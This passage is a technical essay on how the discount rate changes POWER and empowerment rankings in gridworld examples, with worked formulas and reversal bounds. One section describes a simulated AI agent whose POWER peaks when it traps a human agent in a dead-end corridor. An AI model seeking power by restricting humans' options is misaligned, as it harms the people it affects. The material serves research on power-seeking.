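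The differences between cells can be very small at a high discount rate. In the eight-cell maze, the middle cell scores only about 0.001 higher than the junction at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of two states differs by less than (1−γ)/γ if an agent can move between them in one step in either direction. This bound is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. In the 31-cell maze, every cell scores between about 0.9 and 0.97 at that rate, since no two cells are more than 14 steps apart. Each map's colours run from its own lowest score to its highest, so the few bright cells in the centre of the far-sighted map show where POWER is highest, but they don't show that the agent would lose much by starting elsewhere.

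The same change appears on an irregular grid of 220 cells. At γ = 0.1, local features such as junctions determine which cells score highest, while at γ = 0.99 longer distances do. As the discount rate rises from 0.01 to 0.99, high scores are at first spread over many junctions and then concentrate in fewer, more central cells. There are only a handful of example mazes, and Harris says the conclusions of the whole series rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation.

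### Two agents in the same maze

Harris also put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of its possible goals. The AI agent then learns the best policy for each of its own goals against a human agent whose policy is fixed. This order represents an AI that learns much faster than people do. The two agents' goals are independent. A state consists of both agents' positions, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 states.

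States that give the AI agent more POWER tend to give the human agent less, even though the agents' goals are unrelated. This holds at γ = 0.01 and, less strongly, at γ = 0.99.

The experiments then add a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, so one can block the other. The effect of this rule depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0.01, both agents have less POWER when they are next to each other, because each takes away one of the other's next moves. This gives them a shared reason to keep apart, and their scores conflict less than without the rule.

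At γ = 0.99, the rule makes the conflict worse. The AI agent has the most POWER when the human agent is in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner and the AI agent can reach the exit in time to trap the human agent there. The human agent has relatively little POWER in those states. Trapping the human agent brings little benefit on the next step, but the benefit lasts a long time, so it counts for much more at a high discount rate.

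Harris reports, without showing the data, that this advantage became visible fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose. Turner and colleagues prove that a single agent's POWER changes continuously with γ. If this also holds with two agents, the scores did not jump, and the blocking positions may have become visible suddenly because they overtook other states on the map.

### Does POWER always rise with the discount rate?

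Every cell in the maze has more POWER at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.01, but raising γ does not always increase POWER. POWER is an average reward per step, and raising γ moves weight from early steps to later ones. If the agent can do better early on than later, POWER falls. Optimal value, by contrast, never falls as γ rises if rewards are between 0 and 1, because raising γ increases the weight of every future reward and lowers none.

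This happens in the hall that leads only to a kitchen and a study, where the agent gets ⅔ on average after every odd number of steps and ½ after every even number. Therefore

POWER of the hall = (⅔ + γ/2)/(1+γ)

which is 0.667 when γ is close to 0, 0.611 at γ = 0.5, 0.588 at γ = 0.9 and close to 0.583 when γ approaches 1. The kitchen's POWER is (½ + ⅔γ)/(1+γ), which rises from 0.5 towards the same limit.

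POWER falls even more in an example from Turner's dissertation. The agent can choose which of two rewards to collect first, but then has to alternate between them. The better reward averages ⅔ and the worse averages ⅓, so POWER is (⅔ + γ/3)/(1+γ). This falls from ⅔ towards ½, the score of a state with no choice, because the order matters less as the agent becomes more patient.

POWER can also rise and then fall. Turner and colleagues give a formula for worlds in which the agent's choice at one step never affects which states it can reach later, except that it may remain permanently in a stay state. The agent can therefore collect the best available reward at each step. With uniform rewards, POWER is the weighted average over all future steps of k/(k+1), where k is the size of the reach set at that step.

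Turner applies the formula to a state whose reach sets have sizes 2 and 3 on the first two steps and 1 from then on. Its POWER is

(1−γ)(⅔ + ¾γ) + ½γ²

which rises slightly, from 0.667 to 0.674 at γ = 1/6, and then falls towards 0.5. The dissertation compares it with a state where the sizes are 1, 3, 2, 1 and 1, repeating every five steps. That state starts at 0.5 and is at about 0.59 when it overtakes the other, at γ ≈ 0.74. Unlike in the running example, the state that wins at high discount rates does so mainly because the other one runs out of choices.

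POWER never falls as γ rises if the agent can stay put in every state, as it can in the mazes. Its best plan never takes it somewhere with worse prospects, because it could stay where it was instead. The value of what lies ahead therefore never goes down along that plan, so giving more weight to later steps can't lower the average. The condition isn't necessary, since the POWER of the waiting state rises with γ even though the agent can't stay there or in the middle state.

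### When the power-seeking action changes

If the discount rate can change which state has more POWER, it can also change which action counts as seeking power. Turner and colleagues say that an action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER at the given discount rate. In Turner's example, an agent can go up, go down or stay where it is. When the discount rate γ is close to 0, going down leads to the most POWER. When γ is close to 1, staying leads to the most, followed by going up and then going down.

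Two results in the dissertation explain this pattern. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, so in a deterministic world the actions that seek the most POWER are those leading to states with the most possible next states. When γ is close to 1, staying put, if possible, leads to at least as much POWER as any other action, because the agent can still reach everything it could have reached by moving, and the one-step delay barely reduces the value it can obtain.

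A simple world with the same pattern shows how large the changes can be. Suppose going down leads to a state from which the agent can enter any of four rooms, but all four lead to the same stay state. Going up leads to a state with a choice of two stay states, like the two-option state. The table gives the POWER of the state each action leads to.

| Action | What the agent can do next | POWER, γ close to 0 | POWER, γ close to 1 |
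|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Choose among four rooms for one step, then end in one stay state | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Up | Choose between two stay states | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stay | Stay again, go up or go down | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The POWER of the lower state is (1−γ) · 4/5 + ½γ, or 0.8 − 0.3γ, which equals the upper state's ⅔ at γ = 4/9. At γ = 0.3, an agent that goes down instead of up is seeking POWER, with a score of 0.71 against 0.67. At γ = 0.6, the same move gives up POWER, with a score of 0.62 against 0.67. The score for staying approaches 4/5 because the agent can eventually stay in any of four states, which are the starting state, the two above and the one below.

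Turner's dissertation suggests that agents acting optimally at low discount rates might tend to gather POWER as measured at those rates, and that very farsighted ones might tend to gather long-term POWER. It doesn't prove the claim in this form. If the claim holds, different discount rates would lead agents towards different kinds of power, such as having many moves available now or keeping many final outcomes open.

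Staying put scores highest at high discount rates because POWER measures what an agent could still do. An agent that stayed forever in the example would keep all four long-run options but never use the other three, even if its goal gave one of them a much higher reward. Turner compares POWER to money, which consumers earn in order to spend, and gives an example of a policy that takes the action that seeks the most POWER in one state and the least in the next. In the small world, an agent with a high discount rate and a high reward in one of the upper stay states would do best to go up at once. Its POWER would fall from about 0.8 to 0.67 and then to 0.5 as it settled there and collected the reward.

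## When a reversal can occur, and how many times

The POWER ordering of the waiting state and the two-option state reverses exactly once as γ rises. Some other pairs never reverse, and others reverse twice. For a large class of states, the sizes of the reach sets show whether a reversal is possible and limit how many can occur.

### POWER as an average over reach sets

The formula that calculates POWER from the sizes of a state's reach sets applies to states that Turner and colleagues call *time-uniform*. A state is time-uniform if, at every future step t, the states in its reach set either all have the same next states or are all states that the agent can never leave. The waiting state is time-uniform because its reach set contains only the middle state at t = 1 and three stay states from t = 2. The hallway in the house with the garden is not time-uniform because the garden and the cellar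 lead to different places.

For a time-uniform state,

POWER(s,γ) = (1−γ) · [ E₁ + γE₂ + γ²E₃ + … ]

where Eₜ is the expected best of as many random rewards as there are states in REACH(s,t), which is k/(k+1) for k states when rewards are uniform.

Once the reach set consists of stay states, its size no longer changes. A state may appear in the reach sets of several steps, so the rewards at different steps are not always independent. This dependence does not affect the formula, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

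For a state that is not time-uniform, the right-hand side is still an upper limit on POWER, because at step t the agent is somewhere in the reach set and cannot collect more than the best reward there.

### When no reversal can occur

If state A's reach set is at least as large as state B's at every step, A's n-step empowerment is never lower than B's, because empowerment is the logarithm of the reach set's size. If A is also time-uniform, its POWER is at least as high as B's at every discount rate. B need not be time-uniform, because the formula gives A's POWER exactly and can only overstate B's.

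Some pairs of states have equal POWER at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds if the two states have the same next states, like a kitchen and a study that both lead only to the same hall, or if the graph has a symmetry that swaps them.

If A is not time-uniform, larger reach sets do not guarantee more POWER. Suppose an agent starts in a state where it chooses among three one-way corridors, each two cells long and ending in its own stay state. At every future step the agent could be in any of three places, so the starting state's empowerment is log₂ 3 at every horizon, compared with 1 bit for the two-option state. But its POWER is lower than the two-option state's ⅔ when γ is between about 0.39 and 0.78.

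| γ | Three separate corridors | Two-option state |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| close to 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

The agent's first move commits it to one corridor. When γ is close to 0, only the first cell counts, and when γ is close to 1, only the stay state counts, so in both cases the agent gets the best of three rewards. In between, all three places along each route count. A route with a high reward in one place often has a low reward in another, so the best route is worth less than the best of three single rewards. The POWER ordering therefore reverses twice in this example, while the empowerment ordering never does.

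### Counting the crossings

If both states are time-uniform, the number of crossings has a simple limit. Let dₜ be A's expected best reward at step t minus B's. The difference in POWER is

(1−γ) · [ d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + … ]

For any continuous reward distribution, more draws give a higher expected maximum, so dₜ is positive when A's reach set at step t is larger than the other state's, negative when it is smaller and zero when the two are the same size. The number of crossing points between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is at most the number of sign changes in the sequence d₁, d₂, d₃, …, ignoring zeros.

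A single sign change shows why. Suppose A's reach set is smaller up to step m and larger afterwards. Dividing the sum in brackets by γ^(m−1) does not change its sign. Each negative term becomes a constant over a power of γ, so it shrinks in magnitude as γ rises, while each positive term from step m+1 onwards grows. The expression therefore rises with γ and can equal zero only once.

The same argument works for more sign changes. Dividing the sum by a power of γ between the powers on either side of one sign change, then taking the derivative, reverses the sign of every term before that change and of none after it. The sequence then has one fewer sign change. A smooth function has a point of zero slope between any two of its zeros, so each derivative removes at most one zero. Repeating the step until no sign changes remain leaves a sum whose terms all have the same sign, which is never zero.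 The original sum therefore has at most as many zeros as sign changes. This is Descartes' rule of signs for polynomials, and it also holds for infinite sums like this one.

Empowerment changes order exactly when dₜ changes sign. Among time-uniform states, POWER therefore reverses at most as many times as empowerment does.

When γ is close to 0, the earliest difference between the reach sets determines which state has more POWER. When γ is close to 1 and the reach sets settle at different sizes, their final sizes determine this. If the sequence changes sign once and the final sizes differ, the state with more POWER near γ = 0 has less near γ = 1, so there is exactly one crossing, as in the running example.

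If the final sizes are equal, a sign change may not produce a crossing. Suppose one state forces the agent to take a single step, then offers three rooms that all lead to the same two stay states. The reach sets from this state have sizes 1, 3, 2, 2, and so on, while those from the two-option state always have size 2. Empowerment ranks the forced-step state lower at n = 1 and higher at n = 2, and then the two tie. POWER ranks the forced-step state lower at every γ, because it loses 1/6 on the first step and gains only 1/12 on the second.

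The rule also explains why Turner's pair of states cross only once, at γ ≈ 0.737. One state runs out of choices, while the other repeats the reach set sizes 1, 3, 2, 1, 1. The repeating state has the smaller reach set only at step 1. It has the larger one at steps 3, 7 and 8, and then at two of every five steps indefinitely, so the sequence of size differences changes sign only once.

### Three states compared with the two-option state

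Three small worlds show how far the two measures can disagree. Each starts with a choice of three states, while the two-option state offers two. The worlds differ in what comes after that first choice.

- In the *one-pause state*, the three states all lead to a single passage, which leads to three stay states.
- The *two-pause state* is the same except that the passage takes two forced steps.
- In the *return state*, the three states all lead back to the start.

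All three are time-uniform, and their reach sets have these sizes.

| State | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option state | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-pause state | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-pause state | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Return state | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The one-pause state has higher empowerment than the two-option state at n = 1, lower at n = 2 and higher from n = 3 onwards, so empowerment reverses twice. With uniform rewards, its POWER is

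(1−γ)(¾ + ½γ) + ¾γ² = ¾ − ¼γ(1−γ)

Subtracting the two-option state's ⅔ leaves (1 − 3γ + 3γ²)/12. This difference has a minimum of 1/48, at γ = ½, so it is always positive and the POWER ordering never reverses. Compared with the two-option state, the agent loses 1/6 on the forced step but gains 1/12 on the step before and on every step after. The forced step does not have enough weight to cancel those gains at any discount rate.

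In the two-pause state, empowerment is lower than in the two-option state at n = 2 and n = 3 and higher at all other horizons, so the ordering again reverses twice. The two-pause state's POWER is ¾ − ¼(γ − γ³), and its lead over the two-option state is (1 − 3γ + 3γ³)/12. This lead is zero at γ = 0.395 and γ = 0.742, and between those values the two-option state has more POWER. The second forced step causes these reversals because, at moderate discount rates, both forced steps carry substantial weight, while the first choice has lost some of its weight and the final one has not yet gained enough.

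| γ | One-pause state | Two-pause state | Return state | Two-option state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.728 | 0.725 | 0.727 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.690 | 0.654 | 0.656 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.728 | 0.707 | 0.632 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 0.748 | 0.745 | 0.626 | 0.667 |

A longer passage widens the range of γ in which the two-option state has more POWER. With m forced steps, the two states have equal POWER when 1 − 3γ + 3γ^(m+1) = 0.

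| Forced steps | Lower crossing point | Upper crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.395 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.348 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.335 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.958 |

As the final choice moves further away, the lower crossing point approaches ⅓, where that choice is too distant to matter and the agent only weighs a better first step against the forced steps that follow. The upper crossing point approaches 1, because the agent must be more patient for a more distant choice to matter.

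The sign-change limit is the same for every continuous reward distribution, but the actual number of crossings depends on the distribution. As γ rises, the one-pause state falls behind the two-option state and then overtakes it again if a second option adds more than three times as much as a third. With uniform rewards, the second option adds only twice as much. If nine rewards in ten are very close to 1 and the rest are very close to 0, one option averages about 0.9, the best of two about 0.99 and the best of three about 0.999, so the second option adds ten times as much as the third. The one-pause state then has less POWER than the two-option state when γ is between about 0.10 and 0.90.

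The return state has higher empowerment than the two-option state at odd horizons and lower empowerment at even ones, so the order changes at every n, as it does between the hall and the kitchen. The sequence of differences changes sign infinitely often, and the limit on crossings is no help. But POWER is

(¾ + ½γ)/(1+γ)

which equals ⅔ only at γ = ½. In each pair of steps, the return state gains 1/12 on the odd step and loses 1/6 on the even one. The even step has γ times the weight of the odd one, so a pair is worth 1/12 − γ/6. This is positive for every pair when γ is below ½ and negative for every pair when γ is above ½.

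In a finite deterministic world, the POWER ordering of two time-uniform states can reverse only finitely many times as γ varies. Each reach set determines the next, and there are only finitely many sets, so their sizes eventually cycle. The difference in POWER is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ, which has finitely many zeros unless the two states have equal POWER at every γ.

### When the best policy changes

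In a time-uniform state, the best plan for a goal does not depend on γ, because the agent can always take the best reward available next. So no goal's best plan changes in any of the reversals in the three worlds, and the discount rate only changes how much each step counts.

In other states, the plan can also change. Turner and colleagues call this an *optimal policy shift*, meaning that the set of best policies for one reward function changes at some value of γ. One example is the switch from the cellar to the garden at γ = 0.75 in the house with the garden.

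They also prove when such a shift is possible in a deterministic world. Suppose an agent can move to X or to Y, and Y leads in one step to some state Z that X does not lead to. Some reward function has a best action that changes with γ exactly when, for some such X, Y and Z, at least one of these conditions holds:

- the agent cannot move straight to Z from where it is; or
- an agent at X can neither stay there nor move to Y.

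In the house, X is the cellar, and Y and Z are both the garden. The agent can move straight to the garden, but once in the cellar it can neither stay there nor go to the garden, so the second condition holds. In the two-option state neither condition holds, because the agent can go straight to either stay state and remain there. More generally, a shift requires a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

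Some goals produce no shifts even in worlds where other goals do. Turner shows that a goal that rewards only one state produces no shifts in a deterministic world, because the quickest route to that state is best at every γ. Such a goal can produce a shift when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a gamble reaches the rewarded state in one step with probability ½ and otherwise makes it unreachable, while a slower route always gets there in two steps. The gamble is better when γ is below ½, and the slower route is better when γ is above ½.

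### How many shifts one goal can have

Turner and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reward function, two courses of action can change order at most 2|S| − 2 times as γ rises from 0 to 1, where |S| is the number of states. In a finite deterministic world, a fixed policy follows a path and then repeats a cycle forever. The difference in value between two such courses is a fraction whose numerator is a polynomial in γ of degree at most 2|S| − 1, so the difference has at most 2|S| − 1 zeros. One of them is always at γ = 0, which leaves at most 2|S| − 2 points where the order can change.

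In the house, which has three states, the limit is four, but the garden and the cellar change order only once. Turner's dissertation gives a limit of 2|S| − 1, slightly tighter than the 2|S| + 1 in earlier work by Lippman. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the true limit is |S| − 1, and that the total number of shifts for one reward function grows no faster than the square of |S|.

A finite world has finitely many policies, and any two of them change order only finitely often as the discount rate γ varies, so each reward function has a last shift in its optimal policy. This result goes back to David Blackwell's 1962 work. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is best at every discount rate above some threshold less than 1. Once γ passes that threshold, making the agent more patient does not change its behavior.

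However, the last shift can occur at a γ very close to 1. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives an example in which an agent can stay where it is for a small reward ε per step, or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Staying is better exactly when ε is greater than γ^H. With ε = 0.01, the agent starts to prefer walking at γ = 0.631 if the distance is 10 steps, at 0.955 if it is 100, and at 0.995 if it is 1,000.

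Therefore, no single γ below 1 is high enough for every goal. Suppose the walk is 10 steps long and ε is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, about 9.6 per cent of these goals still favour staying, although all of them will eventually favour walking. At γ = 0.999, about 1 per cent do. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that the share of goals that have not yet reached their final policy shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, but in some worlds it stays above zero for every γ below 1.

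Denis also finds that choosing a high enough γ may not be enough in practice. An algorithm that estimates values with even a small error can prefer a policy with a lower long-run average reward than the best policy, because the two policies' values at the starting state can be almost equal. POWER avoids this problem by assuming that the agent finds the best policy for each goal exactly.

### What is known about POWER as a function of γ

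Blackwell's result concerns one goal at a time. POWER averages over infinitely many goals, and their shifts can occur at different discount rates, so a finite number of shifts per goal does not by itself imply a finite number of POWER reversals.

POWER is continuous in γ, and Turner proves that it has a limit as γ approaches 0 or 1. In a deterministic world where no reward function has a policy shift, POWER is also a rational function of γ (one polynomial divided by another). Two different rational functions can be equal at only finitely many points, so any two states in such a world either have equal POWER at every γ or have POWER curves that cross only finitely many times.

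For worlds with shifts, Turner only conjectures that POWER is *piecewise* rational, with different formulas on different ranges of γ. A building with two corridors, each leading to its own room, shows how this happens. Suppose the left corridor is worth 0.9 and its room 0.2, while the right corridor is worth 0.5 and its room 0.8. The best choice changes from left to right at γ = 0.4. Other goals change at other values, and averaging over uniform rewards gives, for γ up to ½,

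POWER = ½ + (1−γ)/6 + γ²/(12(1−γ)) − γ³/(60(1−γ)²)

For γ above ½, the formula is the same with γ and 1−γ exchanged. As γ increases, POWER falls from ⅔ to 0.617 at γ = ½ and then rises back to ⅔. The two formulas meet smoothly at γ = ½, but no single rational function covers both.

With uniform rewards, a geometric argument supports the conjecture for every finite world. Each reward function is a point in a cube with one dimension per state. At a given γ, the cube divides into flat-sided regions, and one course of action is best throughout each region. The corners of these regions are rational functions of γ. Each region's contribution to POWER is also a rational function of γ, as long as the arrangement of corners stays the same. That arrangement can change only where one of a finite list of rational functions equals zero, so it changes finitely often. For any two states, there is therefore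 some γ below 1 above which either one state always has more POWER or the two always tie.

The argument does not work for every reward distribution, because with an irregular distribution the weight of a region need not be a rational function of γ. Turner's conjecture covers all bounded distributions. Turner and colleagues make a related conjecture, without proving it, about the share of goals for which each course of action is best. They propose that any two such shares are equal either at every γ or at only finitely many values of γ.

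### The two ends of the scale

At γ = 0, an agent gives no weight to future reward, so researchers define POWER there as the limit as γ approaches 0. In a deterministic world with independent rewards, this limit is the expected highest reward among the possible next states, as in the short-sighted map of the maze. When actions have random results, it is the expected reward on the next step if the agent picks the best action for each goal.

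A fixed policy in a finite deterministic world eventually repeats a cycle, and the rewards collected before the cycle lose all their weight as γ approaches 1. The limit of a state's power therefore depends only on the highest average reward per step among the cycles the agent can reach. The one-pause and two-pause states both approach ¾, because each gives access to three stay states. The return state approaches ⅝, the average of ½ for the start and ¾ for the best of the other three states.

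Turner and colleagues prove that at γ = 1, if an agent can get from one state to another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second. It has strictly more exactly when the move makes some cycle unreachable.

Because POWER is continuous in γ, comparing two states at both limits can show that their order reverses, even when the states are not time-uniform. If state A has more next states than state B, but B has the higher limit at γ = 1, their POWER must cross at least once. The comparison cannot rule out a reversal, however. For example, the state with three separate corridors has more POWER than the two-option state near γ = 0 and γ = 1, but less in between.

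If every state can reach every other, all states have the same POWER at γ = 1. An agent in the 31-cell maze can eventually stand on whichever cell it likes best, so the POWER of every cell approaches 31/32, or about 0.969, as γ approaches 1. The central cells keep their small lead when γ is just below 1 and lose it only in the limit.

The result for worlds with chance depends on the agent being certain to reach its destination eventually. If, for any two states, some policy gives the agent a chance of getting from one to the other, it can keep trying until it gets there, and all states again tie. The states may not tie if the agent has only one attempt. Suppose every action in a state has an even chance of leading to a place with high POWER or one with low POWER, and the agent can never come back. The state's POWER at γ = 1 is then halfway between the two, so it is lower than that of the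 high-POWER place.

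## Measures that combine several horizons

Different horizons can put different states first. Adding up the scores over many horizons keeps any single one from deciding the order, but the sum needs a weight for each horizon, and changing the weights can also reverse the order of two states.

### Discounted empowerment

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, add up n-step empowerment over many values of n. Writing Empₙ(s) for the n-step empowerment of state s, their *discounted empowerment* is

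Emp₁(s) + λEmp₂(s) + λ²Emp₃(s) + … + λ^H · Emp_(H+1)(s)

The weight λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1, and H is the fixed number of steps in an episode, after which the agent starts again. λ looks like a discount rate, but it multiplies empowerment scores instead of rewards.

Discounted empowerment sums over horizons and is meant to prevent flat maps at long horizons, like the one in Schneider and colleagues' gridworld at 32 steps. The sum includes shorter horizons, at which the squares still differ. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a designer no longer needs to find the right horizon for each world.

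The sum also ranks the hall against the kitchen. The hall scores 1 bit only at odd horizons, and the kitchen only at even ones. With no cut-off, the sum is 1/(1−λ²) for the hall and λ/(1−λ²) for the kitchen, so the hall ranks higher for every λ below 1, as it does under POWER.

### The pre-training experiments

Schneider and colleagues tested whether an agent benefits from learning to seek empowerment before it has a task. The agent first learned to move to squares with high empowerment, then to reach a particular goal square. It could move in four directions or wait, and each episode lasted 32 steps. They used REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm, and trained the agent separately for every possible goal square, for a total of 835 runs.

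Agents first trained on empowerment learned their tasks from less data than agents that started from scratch. The benefit was smaller when the horizon n was short or too long, and discounted empowerment did best. Schneider and colleagues report that performance depended on n but hardly on λ, so they used λ = 0.95 throughout. They plot results for different n but not for different λ.

The gains were smaller with more advanced algorithms. PPO showed no clear improvement, while DQN learned faster and reached better final results. A further test in a world with random movement used 5-step empowerment, so it did not evaluate the discounted version.

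λ may matter little because of the kind of world they used. The agent can stand still and can reach almost any square within 32 steps, so no square is permanently better than another. A world with one-way doors would be a harder test.

The experiment also has three settings that determine how far ahead the agent looks. At λ = 0.95, about half of the weight is on the first ten horizons. The cut-off at H = 32 removes about 18 per cent of the weight of an infinite sum. The learning algorithm then discounts the empowerment scores along the agent's path at γ = 0.99.

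### The running example

Changing λ can reverse the order of the waiting state and the two-option state. With no cut-off, multiplying the sum by 1−λ gives a weighted average of empowerment in bits. The two-option state scores 1 bit at every λ. The waiting state scores λ · log₂ 3, because it has 0 bits at n = 1 and log₂ 3 bits afterwards. The waiting state therefore scores higher only when λ is above 1/log₂ 3, or about 0.631.

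For POWER, the crossing point is γ = 0.667. If we set both λ and γ to 0.65, discounted empowerment ranks the waiting state higher (1.03 bits against 1) and POWER ranks it lower (0.6625 against 0.6667). Since λ and γ weight different things, we have no strong reason to expect the two measures to agree.

The crossing point also depends on the cut-off H. It stays at 0.631 with H = 32, but rises to 0.662 with H = 5 and 0.900 with H = 2. With H = 1, the two-option state scores higher at every λ.

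The sign-change rule for POWER also applies to discounted empowerment. The difference between two states' discounted empowerment is a power series in λ whose coefficients are the differences in their n-step empowerment. Raising λ therefore changes the order of the two states at most as many times as raising n does. Unlike the rule for POWER, this one holds even if the states are not time-uniform.

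| State compared with the two-option state | Changes of order in n-step empowerment | Crossing points, discounted empowerment | Crossing points, POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting state | at n = 2 | 0.631 | 0.667 |
| One-pause state | at n = 2 and n = 3 | none | none |
| Two-pause state | at n = 2 and n = 4 | 0.479 and 0.670 | 0.395 and 0.742 |
| Return state | at every n from 2 | 0.585 | 0.500 |
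| Three separate corridors | none | none | about 0.39 and 0.78 |

The ranking of the locked room and the endless corridor also still reverses as λ changes. The prisoner in the room has more discounted empowerment than the person in the corridor at λ = 0.78 and less at λ = 0.80.

### Options that are a long way off

POWER and discounted empowerment differ most when the options are far away. If the options come after 110 forced steps, POWER at γ = 0.99 ranks two immediate options above any number of delayed ones, but discounted empowerment with λ = 0.99 and no cut-off ranks nine delayed options above two immediate ones. The table gives the fewest delayed options that rank above two immediate ones.

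| Forced steps | POWER, γ = 0.99 | Discounted empowerment, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 3 |
| 70 | 6 | 5 |
| 100 | 22 | 7 |
| 109 | 640 | 8 |
| 110 | no number is enough | 9 |
| 200 | no number is enough | 177 |
| 300 | no number is enough | about 1.4 million |

This happens because rewards have a maximum, while the logarithm of the number of options can grow without limit. Having k options after a delay of ℓ steps counts for more than having two immediately when λ^ℓ · log₂ k > 1, and some k always satisfies this.

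The number needed grows quickly, though. After 500 forced steps it has 46 digits, so in a world of realistic size discounted empowerment also ignores options that are far enough away. A cut-off is more abrupt. With H = 32, a state with 110 forced steps scores 0 whatever comes after them.

### Averaging POWER over discount rates

Someone who cannot decide on a discount rate might average POWER over all of them. If every γ between 0 and 1 is weighted equally, the waiting state scores 0.625 and the two-option state 0.667. If the average covers only rates between 0.5 and 1, the waiting state scores 0.6875, which is higher than the two-option state's score.

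The waiting state's POWER is ½ + γ/4, which is linear in γ, so its average POWER equals its POWER at the average γ. It has the higher average POWER whenever the average γ is above ⅔. For a range of γ that ends at 1, this happens when the lowest γ is above ⅓.

Weighting every discount rate equally can mean more than one thing. If γ runs from 0 to 0.99, the effective horizon runs from 1 to 100 steps. Spreading the weight evenly over γ gives an average rate of 0.495, and the two-option state counts as more powerful. Spreading it evenly over the effective horizons gives an average rate of about 0.953, and the waiting state counts as more powerful.

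Averaging over discount rates also lets the rescaling in POWER change which state ranks higher, which it can't do at a single rate. When both measures are averaged evenly over γ from 0 to 0.99, the waiting state has the higher average optimal value (about 3.1 against 2.9) but the lower POWER (0.624 against 0.667). Average optimal value becomes very large when γ is near 1, so those rates dominate its average.

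All of these methods assign a weight to each future step. In POWER, the waiting state loses 1/6 on the next step and gains 1/12 on every later one, so it ranks higher if the next step carries less than a third of the total weight. Averaging over discount rates from 0 to 1 gives that step half the weight, and averaging from 0.5 to 1 gives it a quarter, so the waiting state ranks higher only under the second average.

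In worlds where the best plan depends on γ, an average over discount rates may overstate what an agent can achieve. It scores a state as if the agent could follow a different plan for each rate, but a single agent has to choose one. This problem doesn't arise with time-uniform states, such as the waiting state and the two-option state.

### Hyperbolic discounting and changes of mind

A mixture of discount rates weights future rewards differently from any single rate. For example, averaging γ^t evenly over γ from 0 to 1 gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+t), so the weights are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. This is a case of *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the weight is 1/(1+kt) for some positive k. Each step reduces the weight by a smaller proportion than the last, while exponential discounting reduces it by the same proportion at every step.

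Fedus and colleagues built a learning agent that approximates hyperbolic discounting, because evidence from psychology, economics and neuroscience suggests that people and animals discount this way. They also found that learning values for several horizons at once often improved on Rainbow, a strong existing agent, with or without hyperbolic discounting. This is a good reason to use several horizons in training, but it doesn't establish how to weight them when comparing states.

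Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent's preferences change as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. With weights of 1, ½ and ⅓ on successive steps, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising has weight 1 and the benefits have weight ½, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and the agent goes home.

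They cite a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such changes, provided the weight depends only on the delay. Measures of power that average over discount rates therefore have the same problem. Suppose one corridor of forced steps leads to the waiting state and another of equal length leads to the two-option state, and we compare the entrances using POWER averaged over γ from 0 to 1.

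- With no corridor, the two-option state scores higher.
- With one forced step, the two entrances tie.
- With two or more, the entrance that leads to the waiting state scores higher.

An agent that uses this average to choose between two-step corridors would pick the one leading to the waiting state, then rate the two-option state higher on arrival. This reversal can't happen with a single γ, because each forced step multiplies the difference between the two states' scores by the same factor.

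The agent can avoid the change of mind if the range of rates represents uncertainty about a constant risk that the process will end. Each step it survives is evidence that the risk is low, so after D steps it should weight each rate γ in proportion to γ^D. After two steps the average rate has risen from ½ to ¾, which is above ⅔, so the waiting state still ranks higher on arrival. The order changes only if the agent goes back to the original average at every step.

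A cut-off can cause the same problem for discounted empowerment. With λ = 0.95 and H = 32, as in Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the waiting state ranks higher when its options are up to 30 forced steps away. At 31 steps the two-option state ranks higher, because only two horizons in the sum are long enough to reach the waiting state's options.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that no one has shown a fixed discount rate to be suitable for general use. He starts from seven axioms about rational choice, one of which requires an agent's preferences between plans to stay the same after it acts. From these he derives a discount factor that can vary with the state and the action, and can exceed 1 as long as there is discounting in the long run. An agent can therefore be consistent over time without one constant γ, but defining a measure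 of power with a varying rate would require more choices about time.

### Time in measures of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should try to increase the power of the people it affects. They measure a person's power at any moment, in bits, by roughly how many goals the person could achieve, giving less weight to goals the person is less likely to reach.

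The measure has two discount rates. One, γ_h, lowers the value of a person's goal the longer it takes to reach. The other, γ_r, sets how much weight the AI system gives to people's power later compared with now. A third parameter, η (eta), controls how strongly the measure favours keeping power steady over time.

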